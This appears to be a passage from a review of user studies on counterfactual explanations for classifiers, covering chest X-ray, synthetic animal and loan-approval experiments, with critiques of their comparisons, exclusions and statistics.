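Delaney and colleagues averaged everyone's edited versions of each image to get a single human answer. This can't have exaggerated the size of the edits, because the average image is never farther from the original than the edited versions are on average. But it may have made the edits look more typical than they were, because averaging 42 drawings removes their individual quirks.

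The edits show what people think a 5 looks like, not why the network misclassified the image. If inspectors corrected photographs of missed cracks, they would probably draw long, dark ones. Those drawings could hide the most useful fact about the simple classifier in the previous section, which is that it missed a 1.5 mm crack but would have flagged a 1.75 mm one.

The students' large edits are compatible with the loan study, where people more often chose the closer counterfactual. A small change in a table is as easy to read as a large one and usually takes less effort to carry out, but a small change in a photograph may be impossible to see.

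### Predicting what the model will do

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether counterfactual images help people predict the output of a classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their method trains one network to make X-rays of healthy lungs show pneumonia and another to do the opposite. The altered X-rays have to look real, turn back into the original when the other network reverses the change, and change the classifier's prediction. About 95% of the altered X-rays changed the prediction, compared with 38% when the researchers trained the networks without that last requirement.

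The study randomly assigned 118 people, few of whom had any healthcare experience, to see counterfactual X-rays, LIME heatmaps or LRP heatmaps. Both kinds of heatmap highlight the regions that mattered most to the prediction. Participants predicted the classifier's label for 12 X-rays and learned the classifier's decision after each one.

People shown counterfactuals predicted far more accurately than those shown LRP or LIME explanations, by 1.47 and 1.55 standard deviations respectively, where 0.8 counts as a large difference. They were also more satisfied with the explanations, by 0.70 and 0.64 standard deviations.

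However, the counterfactuals may have revealed the answers. Participants saw an altered version of the X-ray whose label they had to predict, and the classifier always puts a successful counterfactual in the opposite class. If the lungs looked clearer in the altered version, the classifier must have labelled the original as pneumonia. If an altered factory photograph has a bigger crack, Model A must have passed the original. Someone could use this clue without being able to predict the label of a new photograph shown without an explanation.

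The descriptions people wrote afterwards are better evidence that they learned something. Mertes and colleagues asked what the classifier relied on, and checked whether the answers mentioned cloudiness in the lungs, the main sign in the classifier's training data. The counterfactual group again outperformed the LRP group, by 0.85 standard deviations, and the LIME group, by 0.66. Some people in the heatmap groups thought the classifier relied on the abdomen or the spine.

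Studies of other kinds of data disagree about whether counterfactuals help people make predictions. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated app that gives advice about drinking and driving. Participants saw some of the app's decisions, then predicted its decisions for new cases. Their predictions were better when they had seen counterfactuals than when they had seen causal explanations or no explanation. But in an experiment with simulated insulin advice for diabetes, counterfactuals did not improve predictions compared with no explanation, and people followed the advice even when it was wrong.

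### Finding a planted fault

To measure whether people find a fault, researchers have to know what it is. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) invented two kinds of animal made of blocks, which differ in leg position. When the leg position was ambiguous, colour gave the classifier an extra clue, because one kind was more often red and the other more often blue. The researchers also linked block shape to the kind of animal, but not background or posture.

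The trained classifier was tested by changing one attribute at a time to see what it relied on. Changing leg position, colour or block shape shifted its score in a consistent direction, but changing background or posture did not.

To make the counterfactuals, they used an invertible network, which can turn its internal features back into an image. If z is the list of features for an image, the classifier's score is

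score = w · z + b

where w is a list of weights and b a constant. Adding αw to the features raises the score by α(w · w), and running the network backwards from z + αw produces the altered image. Each row of the display showed one animal gradually changing as α increased.

The comparison display was much simpler, a grid of 50 ordinary images in five columns that ran from "very certain" of one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" of the other. It needs only the classifier's scores, so the factory could build one for Model A, while the counterfactuals need a particular type of network. A third display highlighted image regions that corresponded to concepts found automatically in the network.

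Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people, assigned 80 to each display and asked whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the classifier. They analysed the answers of 192. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Attribute | Relevant? | Image grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour | Yes | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93% | 90% | 32% |
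| Background | No | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture | No | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| Average | | 81% | 85% | 32% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not significant (p = 0.44), but it combines two opposite effects. With counterfactuals, people recognised 91% of the relevant attributes on average (recall), compared with 79% for the grid. They also wrongly suspected 25% of the irrelevant ones (the false positive rate), compared with 17%. Counterfactuals may be the better choice when missing a fault would have serious consequences and checking a suspicion takes little effort.

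People falsely suspected the background because the counterfactuals changed it slightly, by about a tenth as much as they changed the animal's colour. Of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this, 12 concluded that the background mattered. An image generator that alters irrelevant details can therefore mislead people even when the alterations are barely visible.

Many people also missed the colour clue because they expected a rule without exceptions. One participant using the grid reasoned that colour couldn't be relevant because both kinds of animal could be blue. Others realised that colour could make one kind more likely without determining the answer. Some people expected strict rules with each of the three displays, so instructions explaining that clues can have exceptions might help more than a new layout.

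The result may slightly overstate how well counterfactuals work. The researchers excluded people whose written answers showed a serious misunderstanding or appeared to be copied, which removed 18 of the 80 people with counterfactuals but only 9 of the 80 with the grid. If a display confuses more people, excluding them makes it look better than it would be in practice.

### How a weak comparison inflates a result

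Sixt and colleagues found that people scored 85% with counterfactuals and 32% with concepts, a difference of more than 50 percentage points. The same counterfactual scores were only about 4 points higher than scores with plain images, a difference that could have been due to chance. If the study had compared counterfactuals only with concepts, it would have shown only the larger advantage.

A poor explanation can be worse than none, which can make a method compared with it look more helpful than it is. In this study, guessing would have averaged 50%, well above the score for concepts. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment that checked for this problem. While learning how a classifier behaved, some participants saw explanations, some saw none, and some saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image regardless of the classifier. People who saw these irrelevant maps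 were worse at predicting the classifier than people who saw no explanation. A method that beats such a map may therefore be no better than showing people the images alone.

The X-ray study compared counterfactuals only with heatmaps, so it can't show how much counterfactuals help compared with no explanation. Heatmaps were also poorly suited to the task. The classifier labeled X-rays by whether the lungs were cloudy, and clear lungs appear in the same part of an X-ray as cloudy ones, so a heatmap could highlight the same region for both labels. Mertes and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains some of the counterfactuals' advantage. A stronger test would include a group that saw X-rays sorted by the classifier's score, like the grid of animals.

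Mertes and colleagues found that counterfactual displays had a large benefit over heatmaps in a task with one main visual sign. Sixt and colleagues found no clear overall benefit over ordinary images in a task with several signs. These results could both be correct, since the tasks differed and neither study repeated the other's comparison.

Adding comparison groups doesn't help if each group is tiny. Delaney and colleagues criticise a study that split only 20 machine-learning experts across ten conditions. The favourable result for one method came from two people who each answered five questions. In another study, with 26 participants, accuracy was 78% with counterfactual regions highlighted, 74% with ordinary highlighting and 71% with no explanation, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

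### Trust in good and bad models

In the X-ray study, counterfactuals also increased trust by 0.58 standard deviations compared with LRP. But the classifier was wrong about six of the 12 X-rays that participants saw, so it's unclear whether more trust was a good thing. Trust did not differ significantly between people who used counterfactuals and those who used LIME, even though the LIME group was much worse at predicting the classifier's decisions.

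Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, studied trust in a model they knew was unfair. The model used census data to recommend whether to grant loans, and in a test it approved 24% of men but only 1.4% of women. Most of the 818 participants were non-experts. In the main comparison, 438 of them each used one of six displays to examine the model's recommendations for seven scenarios. One scenario showed, side by side, a man and a woman who were identical except for sex but received different recommendations.

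The six displays explained single predictions in terms of features such as age and education. Only two showed alternative inputs. CP profiles plot how the score changes as one feature varies, much like the plots in the What-If Tool. Anchors gives a rule under which the prediction stays the same, along with examples that do and don't satisfy it. The other four mainly show how strongly each feature pushed the prediction up or down. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about counterfactual displays.

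| Display | Alternative inputs? | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | No | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | No | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | No | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | No | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| CP profiles | Yes | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | Yes | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (correlation −0.28), apparently because they noticed its bias. Once the researchers accounted for how biased people thought the model was, comprehension had almost no separate relationship with trust.

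The two displays with alternative inputs had the lowest scores for comprehension and perceived bias, and the highest for trust. But they required people to work out for themselves how much each feature mattered, which is what the comprehension questions tested. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that CP profiles were not designed to answer such questions. When they added values to the CP profiles showing how much each feature mattered, comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations and trust fell by 0.26.

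In another experiment, the display stayed the same, but a model that treated men and women more equally replaced the unfair one. Trust rose by 0.44 standard deviations. This is the best evidence here of appropriate trust, because people trusted the fairer model more.

A third experiment used the same unfair model but varied the display. One version added plots of alternative inputs, which appeared when people pointed at a feature, while the other removed the axes to make the display simpler. People who saw the extra plots perceived less bias and trusted the model more, by 0.20 standard deviations, although their comprehension was almost the same. A designer can therefore make an unfair model seem more trustworthy by changing only the display.

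Some of these effects are less certain than the paper suggests. Each version had about 75 participants, and an effect of 0.20 between groups of that size would normally have a p-value of around 0.2, but Kaufman and colleagues report values below 0.001. This suggests that their analysis treated repeated answers from the same person as independent, which makes p-values too small.

Trust rose with counterfactuals in the X-ray study but fell as comprehension rose in the loan study. People in the X-ray study learned that the model predicted pneumonia from cloudy lungs, which is sensible, whereas people in the loan study learned that the model treated being a woman as a reason to refuse a loan. A display that makes a model's reasons clear should increase trust when the reasons are good and reduce it when they are bad.

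People's own interests may matter more than any of the displays. Participants trusted the loan model much more (by 1.26 standard deviations) and thought it was less biased when they expected it to give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them one. At the factory, an inspector might trust Model A because its verdicts usually match the inspector's, so a study of trust there should record how often they match.
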